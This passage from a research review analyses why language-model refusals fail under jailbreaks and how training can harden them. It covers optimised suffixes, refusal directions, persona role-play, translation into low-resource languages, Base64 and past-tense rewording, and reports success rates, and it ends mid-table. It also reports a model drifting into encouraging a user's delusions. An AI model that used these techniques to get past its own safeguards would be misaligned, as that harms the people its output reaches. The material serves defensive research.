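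Across 40 pairs, copying was most effective at the tokens immediately after the harmful word, in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the end of the prompt, where most earlier studies had looked. Like a prefill, a suffix comes after the request, so it can affect later processing but not the activations at the request's tokens.

Hu and colleagues used this to build a detector that reads activations from across the prompt, and trained it without examples of the attacks in their test. It flagged more than 85% of suffix attacks on models from three families, at a setting where it also flagged 10% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It also caught more than 97% of AutoDAN's fluent prompts, so some trace of the harmful intent remains in those activations too. As with prefill, the model appears to represent the harm internally without refusing.

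### Several directions, and a separate signal for harm

Later work has challenged the idea that refusal has only one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones in which every direction could control refusal. A cone contains all the positive combinations of a few basic directions, so it holds infinitely many.

Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. The safety-related ones were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet adding or subtracting any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, with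 additional features that shape the style of each kind.

These findings correct the claim that a model has a single refusal direction, but they do less to weaken the practical conclusion. A model can have many refusal directions and still stop refusing when someone removes one of them, as Coalson and Hong found in all four models. The remaining directions evidently do not compensate for the loss.

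The distinction between recognising harm and refusing is a bigger change to the original account. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction from activations at the tokens that follow it. According to *Minionese*, their causal tests show that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

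Chua and colleagues measured both directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama, the two were most alike around layer 12 and had largely separated by the late layers. At layer 27 of 32, three jailbreaks left different patterns at the end of the prompt:

| Jailbreak | What it changes in the request | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Adds a persona for the model to play | Active | Suppressed |
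| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The single-direction account does not easily explain the PAIR result, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. The result also differs from Coalson and Hong's finding that PAIR weakens the refusal direction. This may be because they averaged over all layers, while this table describes a single late layer.

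PAIR's low harm signal may not mean that the model failed to recognise harm either. Coalson and Hong observed that PAIR often turns a request into a fictional scenario that asks for something slightly different. If the new request is less harmful, the low signal is partly correct, and the attack has changed the request more than it has deceived the model.

Chua and colleagues then looked at the first 32 tokens of the answers. Both signals became strong again while the model was writing harmful text under DAN and PAIR, but only partly recovered under CodeAttack. The harm signal therefore tended to respond to harmful content in the models' own answers even when the disguised request had not triggered it. By then, the models had started to comply, and they usually continued. This matches the pattern of shallow alignment that Qi, Panda and colleagues found with prefills.

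To exploit this, Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both signals on harmful requests and again during harmful answers. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests. The training included ordinary examples of refusals too, so linking the two signals may not account for all of the improvement.

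### Safety features that other features hold down

A finer analysis breaks activations into features. Researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to express one layer's output as a sum of many features, each responding to a fairly specific pattern. One feature in Gemma 2 2B, for example, responds to requests for confidential information. About 99% of the features are inactive on any given prompt, and most methods ignore them.

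A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it or because other features suppress it. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for safety features that other features suppress in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They selected 50 candidates per model that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, and switched them off one at a time. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance when switched off. The strongest, in Gemma 3 4B, did so for 82.5% of the refused requests on which it was active.

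They then used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the models complied. On Qwen3 8B, the activation of one important safety feature fell from 44.1 to 19.9, while the total inhibition it received from other features rose by a factor of 3.3. Six of the ten features they followed in that model showed both changes. This suggests that the jailbreak inhibited the features and did not just remove the wording that activates them.

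A direct intervention supports this reading. Without changing the prompt, Swain and Dutta multiplied the activity of the inhibiting features by eight. The safety features lost 42% of their activation on average, and 29% of refusals became compliance, compared with 5% when they amplified randomly chosen features instead. But most refusals persisted even under the strongest intervention, so suppressing one safety feature is often not enough to produce compliance.

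In the reverse experiment, Swain and Dutta restored a safety feature during a successful jailbreak, or weakened the features that inhibited it, but the model rarely began refusing again. They conclude that refusal relies on several features together, which would explain why removing one can break refusal but restoring one seldom repairs it. A safety feature can therefore remain in the model without being enough to produce safe behaviour, just as a model can retain a memorised fact without stating it.

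Two of the five models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, were base models. Switching off a single feature reversed up to 81% of refusals in the base Gemma, compared with 53.8% in the aligned Qwen3 8B. The models differ in size and maker, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of alignment training. But it shows that refusals in a base model can depend just as heavily on one feature, so alignment training cannot be the only source of this fragility.

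The features also fit poorly with the refusal direction, which can strongly affect refusal without being a good summary of how the model decides. In Qwen3 8B, the features that jailbreaks suppressed most tended to push activations away from the refusal direction, yet switching them off made the model comply. When used to classify whole prompts, the direction separated harmless requests from refused harmful ones no better than chance in Qwen3 8B, and hardly better in Gemma 2 2B. Many of those prompts used elaborate or misleading wording, unlike the plain requests that researchers normally use to calculate the direction.

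### Training models to refuse without the direction

If jailbreaks succeed because refusal depends on one direction, models that can refuse without that direction should resist them. Yu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this with refusal-feature adversarial training, which removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway.

Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce the published results, so they tested a related method, DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens and also trains on prefills. Across five models, it cut the average success rate of their six jailbreaks from 28.4% to 3.3%. It also made the models more cautious. On a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share Gemma 2 2B answered fell from 98% to 34%.

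Latent adversarial training, the method of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, searches during training for changes to the activations that push the model towards a harmful answer, and teaches the model to behave safely despite them. It does not single out any direction. It brought the average down to 2.1%.

Coalson and Hong's own method, fail-closed training, is designed to build several independent routes to refusal. It finds a refusal direction, removes it, and retrains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction, removes both, and so on for ten rounds. A KL penalty keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. The average attack success rate fell to 1.6%. The advantage over latent adversarial training was too small to rule out chance, but the models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training.

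The table gives the attack success rates on two of the models before and after training. The last column gives the results when Coalson and Hong removed the refusal direction themselves and sent plain harmful requests.

| Model | Training | Average of six jailbreaks | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 10.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial | 2.0% | 51.5% |
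| Llama 3 8B | Fail-closed | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 40.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Latent adversarial | 3.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fail-closed | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals about equally in the two original models, yet the jailbreaks worked almost four times as often on Gemma as on the other model. After latent adversarial training, jailbreaks rarely worked on either model, although both still depended heavily on the direction. In two other models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the same training also largely ended that dependence. So dependence on one direction does not by itself make a model easy to jailbreak. The jailbreak text also has to shift the activations far enough, and training can apparently prevent that without removing the dependence.

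The strongest evidence for redundancy comes from a control, a second Llama 3 8B that Coalson and Hong trained in the same way, except that each round removed only the newest direction. This model also learned several directions that could trigger refusal. As they removed more of its ten directions, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 97%. In the model with full fail-closed training, removing all ten raised it from 0% to 1%. On Gemma 2 2B, text jailbreaks also succeeded five times as often against the control as against the fully trained model. Extra refusal training alone therefore does not explain the result.

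Backup refusal signals make jailbreaks less likely to succeed because a jailbreak has to disable all of them. Suppose that a jailbreak disables each of five signals with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. It succeeds 41% of the time if refusal needs all five signals, but only once in 100,000 attempts if any one is enough. The actual benefit must be smaller, because real jailbreaks do not act independently on each signal. In the fail-closed Llama, AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the next three by 25% to 45%.

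The last five of the ten directions were almost inactive on harmful requests, so they do not work as backups. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures. They used the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues to search the finished model for a new direction. Removing that direction raised the attack success rate to 17.0%, compared with 93.0% when they ran the same search on the original model. Training had greatly reduced the weakness but not eliminated it. The tests did not include reasoning models, whose refusals may work differently.

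Fail-closed training also made refusal harder to separate from the model's other abilities. In three of the four original models, Coalson and Hong could switch off neurons linked to safety until at least 85% of harmful requests got past refusal, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than 8%. After the training, no model reached that point until accuracy had fallen by about 19%. They identified refusals by looking for refusal phrases, so some of the answers counted as getting past refusal may have been useless.

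These results suggest that the usual fragility of refusal comes at least partly from how developers train it. Ordinary alignment training rewards a refusal whether it depends on one signal or several, so it has no particular tendency to produce backups. The same could be true of any behaviour that developers train only by its outcome. Backup signals also do not protect the start of the answer. The Llama 3 8B model that could refuse without any of its ten directions still complied after most prefills.

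## Role-play and the distance from the assistant persona

Many jailbreaks that people write by hand ask the model to play a character, such as a criminal or a chatbot without rules, and then put the harmful request to that character. These prompts contain no gibberish and supply no part of the answer. One explanation of why role-play works is that a base model can imitate many characters, and alignment training selects one of them, a helpful assistant, without deleting the others.

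### One network, many characters

The idea comes from *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the writer known as janus, published shortly before ChatGPT's release. It compares a model that has only learned to predict text to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every student who sits an exam, but it is the student who passes or fails. Likewise, the essay distinguishes the simulator (the network) from its simulacra (the characters in the text it produces). A network can predict a character's words without sharing the character's aims, so the same network can write as a nurse or as a murderer.

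The essay is about base models. Scott Alexander applied it to ChatGPT in *Janus' Simulators* (January 2023), where he wrote that a model punished for simulating bad characters will start simulating good ones, until it plays only the helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the current version of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training elicits and refines one.

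Almost any behaviour can be explained after the fact as that of a character, so it matters what would count against the idea that models play characters. Janus argues that a network with its own desire to predict well should try to make its future text more predictable, and that nothing in the training encourages this. Finding such behaviour would be a serious problem for the idea. The discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* also raises the possibility that heavier reinforcement learning might produce goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character. It would also count against the idea if alignment training had to build the assistant from nothing, or if jailbroken models stayed in the assistant character by every internal measure. Researchers can test the last two if they can measure which character a model is playing.

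### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed such a measure for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and collected 1,200 answers for each by combining five instructions with 240 questions. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the tested model had taken on the role. They then averaged the activations at a middle layer over the tokens of the answers, treating full and partial performances of a role separately, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

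They looked for the direction along which these vectors differed most, which was much the same in all three models. Ghosts, bards and hermits were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, were almost at the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, these answers were far from both ends.

This suggested a simpler definition of the axis:

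a = mean(ordinary answers) − mean(fully played roles)

If v is the same direction scaled to length one, the position of an activation h is the dot product h · v. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant persona. The measure is partial, since Lu and colleagues found that all the role directions together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats.

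When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models took on roles more completely. Before the push, Qwen answered as a language model from Alibaba even when told to be an economist. Afterwards, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Under a stronger push, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose.

### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues tested whether alignment training creates the axis by giving the base version of Gemma the answers that the aligned version had written in its roles, then repeating the analysis. The three main directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the aligned model, where 1 means the same direction. Since the aligned model wrote the text, the result shows that base Gemma distinguishes the characters when it reads them, but not how often it would produce them itself.

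In a second test, Lu and colleagues did have base models write text. They added the axis from aligned models to the activations of base Gemma 2 27B and base Llama 3.1 70B while these completed sentences in which a speaker describes their job or personality. When pushed towards the assistant end, the models described more therapists and consultants, more friendly and helpful speakers, and fewer people with a religious calling. They conclude that the assistant is built mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

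*Many Are My Names* (2026) also supports a pretraining origin. It reports that the features separating the assistant from role-play partly overlap with those separating the assistant from storytelling, which is abundant in every base model's training data. The AI part of the persona may also come from pretraining. A commenter on *Will any crap cause emergent misalignment* points out that recent base models have already learned how chatbots behave.

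### Drift during a conversation

A model can move away from the assistant end of the axis without an attack. Lu and colleagues had three commercial models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The target models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Qwen went from cautious answers about AI consciousness to encouraging a user's delusions about it.

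The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change since its previous answer. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on where the model was before, although each message also reflects the conversation so far. The model can also return to its earlier position. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a broker of insider information, it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, its position was back in the usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

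Longer sessions complicate the result for coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations, following coding agents through sessions of up to thousands of steps, and found substantial drift in some models. A single reminder of the assistant role largely restored the usual manner. Models can also drift from another persona back towards the assistant. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), agents that had been playing another persona seemed to keep it after the instruction disappeared, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked directly. Claude was also the identity of the software they were running in, so the model's weights may not be the only cause.

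### Persona jailbreaks and activation capping

Lu and colleagues' main safety test used 1,100 combinations of a persona and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases with the persona, and in 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the same questions without it. Another language model judged the answers, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a set of 200.

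The gap overstates how much refusal the personas overcame, because some of the questions are harmless on their own. For example, one asks a business owner how to reduce overhead costs. The model has no reason to refuse this question by itself, and a harmful answer becomes likely only when the persona, a notorious tax evader, changes what the question means.

Pushing activations towards the assistant end sharply reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models mostly engaged with the question and steered it towards something harmless. A constant push can damage other abilities, though, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the position falls below a threshold τ:

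h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), h is (3, −1) and τ is 6. The position is 1, which is 5 below τ, so the formula adds 5v and gives (6, 3), whose position is 6. If the position had already been above 6, the activation would have stayed the same.

Lu and colleagues applied this at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with thresholds based on the positions they recorded earlier. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests, covering instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall, and a few settings raised them slightly. They chose the best of many settings using these same kinds of tests, so the trade-off might be somewhat worse on new ones.

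This is good causal evidence that persona jailbreaks work partly by moving the model away from the assistant persona. It is also evidence that they also work in some other way, because if 65.3% to 88.5% of answers are harmful at the start, a 60% reduction still leaves 26% to 35% harmful.

Distance from the assistant persona only partly explains which characters give harmful answers. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The model's position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant persona makes harmful answers possible,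 but whether the model gives them depends largely on its new character.

The three models are also much less capable than current frontier models, and none reasoned before answering. Lu and colleagues had turned off reasoning in Qwen.

### Who the model takes the user to be

How the model represents the user matters, as well as the role it plays itself. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues studied this in *Who's asking?* (2024), using Llama 2 13B chat and 100 dangerous requests that another model had reworded to sound less suspicious. They turned statements about a type of user, such as a selfish or an altruistic one, into yes/no questions. They averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers to get a direction for that type, then added or subtracted it at one layer while the model processed a request.

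The model answered 39% of the requests without any intervention. It answered more when Ghandeharioun and colleagues made it treat the user as altruistic. The rate was highest, at 52%, when they subtracted the direction for a selfish user. Subtracting a direction for refusal, built the same way, raised the rate by only 7.7% of its original value, or about three more answers per 100 requests.

Removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found has a far stronger effect, so this study does not show that the perceived user is generally a better target than refusal. The study's directions for selfishness and refusal also overlapped heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.88. Some of that overlap comes from the method, since both directions point towards the answer "yes". Even the directions for refusing and complying pointed partly the same way.

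To see why the intervention worked, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also copied the altered activations into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the motive for the request. When they had subtracted the selfish direction, the model gave innocent motives, such as describing a request about making a loud noise with household items as a fun project to help someone relax. The intervention therefore seems to work partly by making the request look harmless. To the extent that it does, it isn't restoring a willingness to help with harm.

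Attackers limited to text had less success. When statements about the user's character came before the request, only claims of curiosity clearly raised the answer rate, and most antisocial claims lowered it. The model may treat claims of good intentions as suspicious. The measurements are rough, because the judge counted any willingness to start answering as an answer, and human raters agreed with each other only moderately.

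### The base model's character or a new one

The characters in persona jailbreaks probably come mostly from pretraining. Developers have no reason to teach a model how a human trafficker talks, and the base Gemma model already distinguished the roles.

Persona jailbreaks most plausibly combine a character from the base model with obedience that alignment training strengthened. A base model given the same character description might continue it with more description, or with a scene in which the police arrive. The jailbroken models answered the question, stayed in character and often set out their advice as a list. This is typical of an assistant, and alignment training also rewards following instructions to play a role.

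Training after pretraining can also make a bad character easier to elicit. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it also became misaligned on unrelated questions. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a model that retraining had given an evil persona. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated the direction for that persona, while failed direct requests did not. This difference may come from writing harmful text rather than from the persona, but it suggests that a jailbreak can activate a character that later training strengthened.

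Lu and colleagues did not measure how often base models give harmful answers in the same roles, so their success rates cannot show how much of the original behaviour returned. Measuring that would require presenting each character to a base model in a story or an interview, then comparing its answers with the jailbroken model's in both harmful content and style.

### Attacks that involve no character

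The account explains little about several other jailbreaks. Ordinary text continuation already explains most of the effect of a prefill, though a prefill can also be described as the first words of a more compliant character. Repeating a word also derails base models that have no assistant persona to leave. Ciphers and reversed words disguise the request but don't prompt the model to adopt a different character.

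*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that the persona a model is playing strongly affects how well optimised suffixes work on it. But searching for suffixes with the persona in place gave no further gain, and 79.6% of the searches ended with exactly the same suffix. Apparently, a persona can weaken a model's resistance to a suffix without explaining what the suffix does.

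Long prompts full of harmless questions and answers are the hardest jailbreaks to explain by distance from the assistant persona, because they show an assistant doing its normal job. Ordinary how-to questions kept Lu and colleagues' models near the assistant end of the axis. Yet in tests by Kim and colleagues, these long prompts made the aligned Llama more compliant than its base model, though most of them also opened with an instruction to misbehave. Measuring the model's position on the axis during the attack would help show whether such prompts move it away from the assistant persona, but Lu and colleagues tested only jailbreaks that use a persona.

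Requests in languages with little training text may involve a weaker assistant persona rather than a rival one. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the assistant directions in different languages with the English one. The average cosine similarity was 0.725 for languages with plentiful training text and 0.604 for those with little.

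## Requests in rare languages and unusual formats

Models may refuse less in languages with little training text because the assistant persona is weaker in those languages. A simpler possible explanation is that safety training hardly covered them. Pretraining covers much of the web, including Zulu, computer code and Morse code, while developers' safety examples are mostly plain requests in English. If this is the cause, refusal is fragile for the kinds of input that safety training rarely included.

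*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this problem mismatched generalisation. It also describes a second way safety training can fail, called competing objectives, in which the goals of training conflict.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. For example, a quiz app's developer might forbid its model to reveal the answers. If a player asks for a reply of exactly one word, with no apology, a proper refusal would break the player's rule, so the model has to disobey either the player or the developer.

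Mismatched generalisation could occur if the developer trained the quiz model to keep answers secret but used only English questions. The model learned Welsh in pretraining, so it understands a question in Welsh, but it may answer because it was never trained to keep answers secret in that language.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They read the answers themselves and counted any on-topic reply as a success, whatever its quality. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests. It complied with 22% when told to open with enthusiastic agreement, compared with 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!". A required opening works much like a prefill, except that the model has to write it and can refuse. Rules that excluded the usual words of a refusal raised compliance to 25%, and reversing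 those rules lowered it to zero. The samples are small (22% is seven requests and 6% is two), and Claude never complied when told how to open. Still, the controls suggest that the content of the instructions mattered.

To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 and Claude had both apparently learned to read it in pretraining. When the request and the reply were both in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests and Claude with 38%. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 complied with 9% and Claude with 0%. The drop suggests that an unfamiliar input was usually not enough on its own to get past refusal. Wei and colleagues suggest that the reply's format matters because, as with a prefill, a partly written answer influences whether the model goes on to refuse.

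Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will solve neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, including the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its predecessor. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a larger model understands more kinds of input, so safety training has more to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91% of the Base64 requests and harmful ones to only 3%, apparently because it could not read them. GPT-4 could read them, which made it vulnerable. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. But role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, so the results show that scale changes which attacks work, but not that it makes models easier to attack overall.

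Developers can also close a particular gap once they know about it. In October 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that Base64 encoding bypassed GPT-4's safeguards for only one of 520 requests. This is not strictly comparable with the earlier result because the requests were different, but OpenAI may well have trained the model against the encoding.

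### Translation attacks in 2023

Translating harmful requests into other languages could still get GPT-4 to engage with them. Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put the 520 requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. People then judged whether each answer engaged with the request. GPT-4 engaged with 1.0% of the requests when they were sent in English.

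| Languages | Compliance in each language | Compliance in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource: Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani | 16.0% to 53.1% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource: Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew | 2.3% to 13.3% | 21.9% |
| High-resource: Mandarin, Arabic, Italian, Hindi | 0.6% to 6.5% | 11.0% |

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. The 79.0% success rate is for an attacker who gets four tries at each request. Zulu, the most effective single language, worked on 53.1% of requests.

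Low compliance did not always mean refusal. GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the requests in Hmong, but two thirds of its answers were unclear, and it often just named the language or translated the request. The study could not determine why the safeguards failed, since only OpenAI knew what was in GPT-4's training data.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) found that, on its *MultiJail* benchmark, language mattered much less once the attacker added a jailbreak instruction. Without the instruction, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of requests in English, 4.3% in three other high-resource languages and 11.3% in three medium-resource ones. With it, the rates were 72.1%, 81.9% and 81.5%.

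### How far the gap has closed

The most direct update is *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute that repeated MultiJail on 13 models, most released in 2025 or later. The average rate of unsafe answers was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The table shows how much higher the unsafe rate was in low-resource languages for some of these models.

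| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |

The average may understate the effect of translation alone. Lee and colleagues collected 630 answers per model and language, about twice the number of requests in MultiJail, so they may have included the version with the jailbreak instruction. That instruction makes differences between languages harder to see.

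Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested translation alone, into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, on seven somewhat older commercial models in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. However, they used only 47 requests, and English had the lowest rate on every model, so a small gap between English and the other languages could remain.

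Conversations over several turns were far more effective, but they also worked in English, with success rates from 52.7% to 83.6%. When native speakers replaced machine translation, the average success rate across all the languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but their English results count against that, because success rose by 15 percentage points in English, which needed no translation, and by less in Xhosa and Zulu. The human testers could adapt to the model's replies, which probably explains much of the gain.

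Using another language can even make a model more cautious. Lee and colleagues tested 14 models on their own benchmark of security-related requests, and the average score for harmful content was 10.2 points lower in Korean than in English. Most of the requests contained jailbreak tactics, which may work best in the language they were written for. When the team removed these tactics, the closed models still scored slightly lower in Korean, but the open models were less safe in Korean than in English.

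Small open models still refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones, such as Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. In the low-resource languages, Gemma 2 9B refused 70.3% and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 28.8%. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports a similar drop in refusals, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages.

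Lower refusal rates can overstate the danger. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), three of four open models refused less often in Somali, but most of their Somali answers were incoherent, off-topic or in another language. Poor writing can also hide compliance, but an attacker who reads English can get around this by asking for answers in English. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports that attacks with requests in Punjabi succeeded 68.9% of the time, and 82.2% when the model had to answer in English.

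Translation alone has largely stopped working on the leading commercial models, at least in the languages researchers have tried. It still works on small open models, especially when they can answer in a language they write well.

### Missing refusal or a missed trigger

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may be unable to refuse in Yoruba, or it may have a way to refuse that the request fails to trigger. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether languages share a refusal direction, using the same requests translated into 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

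Researchers calculated the models' refusal direction from English requests and removed it while the models processed other languages. Compliance rose sharply in all of them. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai requests also worked, typically raising compliance to around 90% or more. Even in Yoruba, removing the English direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 57% to 87%, so most of its remaining refusals in that language depended on the same direction.

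Adding the direction instead cut Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, and to zero in most other languages. The model could therefore refuse many requests in Yoruba, but ordinary requests did not activate the direction strongly enough.

Wang and colleagues blame poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English, but their measurements only partly support this. Llama scored 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German on a standard measure of how cleanly two groups separate. Separation was worst in German, yet Llama refused almost all harmful German requests.

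Aziz and colleagues offer a better explanation. They calculated a direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each request by how far its activation lay along that direction. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a better than 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one, including in languages where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages.

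Suppose a model refuses anything that scores above 5. Harmful English requests score 8 and harmless ones score 2. If harmful Amharic requests score 4 and harmless ones score 0, the scores still separate the two Amharic groups perfectly, but the model answers both.

If so, moving the threshold should repair much of the damage, and it did. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. They added the direction when the classifier flagged a request as harmful and removed it otherwise. Average refusal of harmful requests in six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half the gap to the high-resource rate. Refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

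The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier missed the request in 93.7% of these failures. In Qwen, the classifier caught the request in 67.8% of them, but the model still did not refuse after the direction was added.

Using a different method, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, also found refusal mechanisms shared across languages. They traced chains of neurons that contribute to refusal and identified those English shares with nine other languages. Languages that shared more of these chains with English were safer. When they replaced the shared chains' activity with its average on harmless text, attack success outside English rose from 32.5% to 91.7% on Qwen3 8B, while disrupting random chains changed almost nothing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was smaller, from 31.4% to 52.7%.

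The main evidence on the other side comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They calculated a separate harmful-minus-safe direction for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English direction each one retained:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The result was under 10%, and often negative, for every pairing of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. The researchers conclude that these models have no universal representation of harm.

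This conflicts with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Amharic and Swahili. The two studies used different requests and layers, which may explain part of the conflict. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer in each model where removing the direction reduced refusal most, while Oppong and colleagues mainly measured layer 16 in every model. Oppong and colleagues also did not test whether adding the English direction restores refusal. The interventions are stronger evidence, and they favour a missed trigger in most cases. They do not cover Twi or Hausa, where a model may understand too little for any trigger to work.

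These findings may not show that suppressed behaviour was restored. If alignment training never taught a model to refuse in Yoruba, then it never suppressed answers in Yoruba, and there was nothing to restore. To test this, researchers would have to give the base models the same requests in the same languages. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Aziz and colleagues did so.

### Adding the missing kinds of input

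If gaps in the safety data cause the weakness, adding a kind of input to that data should make the model robust to it. Explanations based on an answer's opening words or on a single refusal direction do not predict this. A model could learn to refuse many more kinds of request while still starting every refusal the same way and depending on the same direction.

In the clearest test, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, changed requests for instructions into past-tense questions about how people used to do the same thing. The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 57% with one rewording per request, and to 88% with 20. They then retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested it on requests that were not in the training data.

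| Refusals in the retraining data | Success of past-tense requests | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
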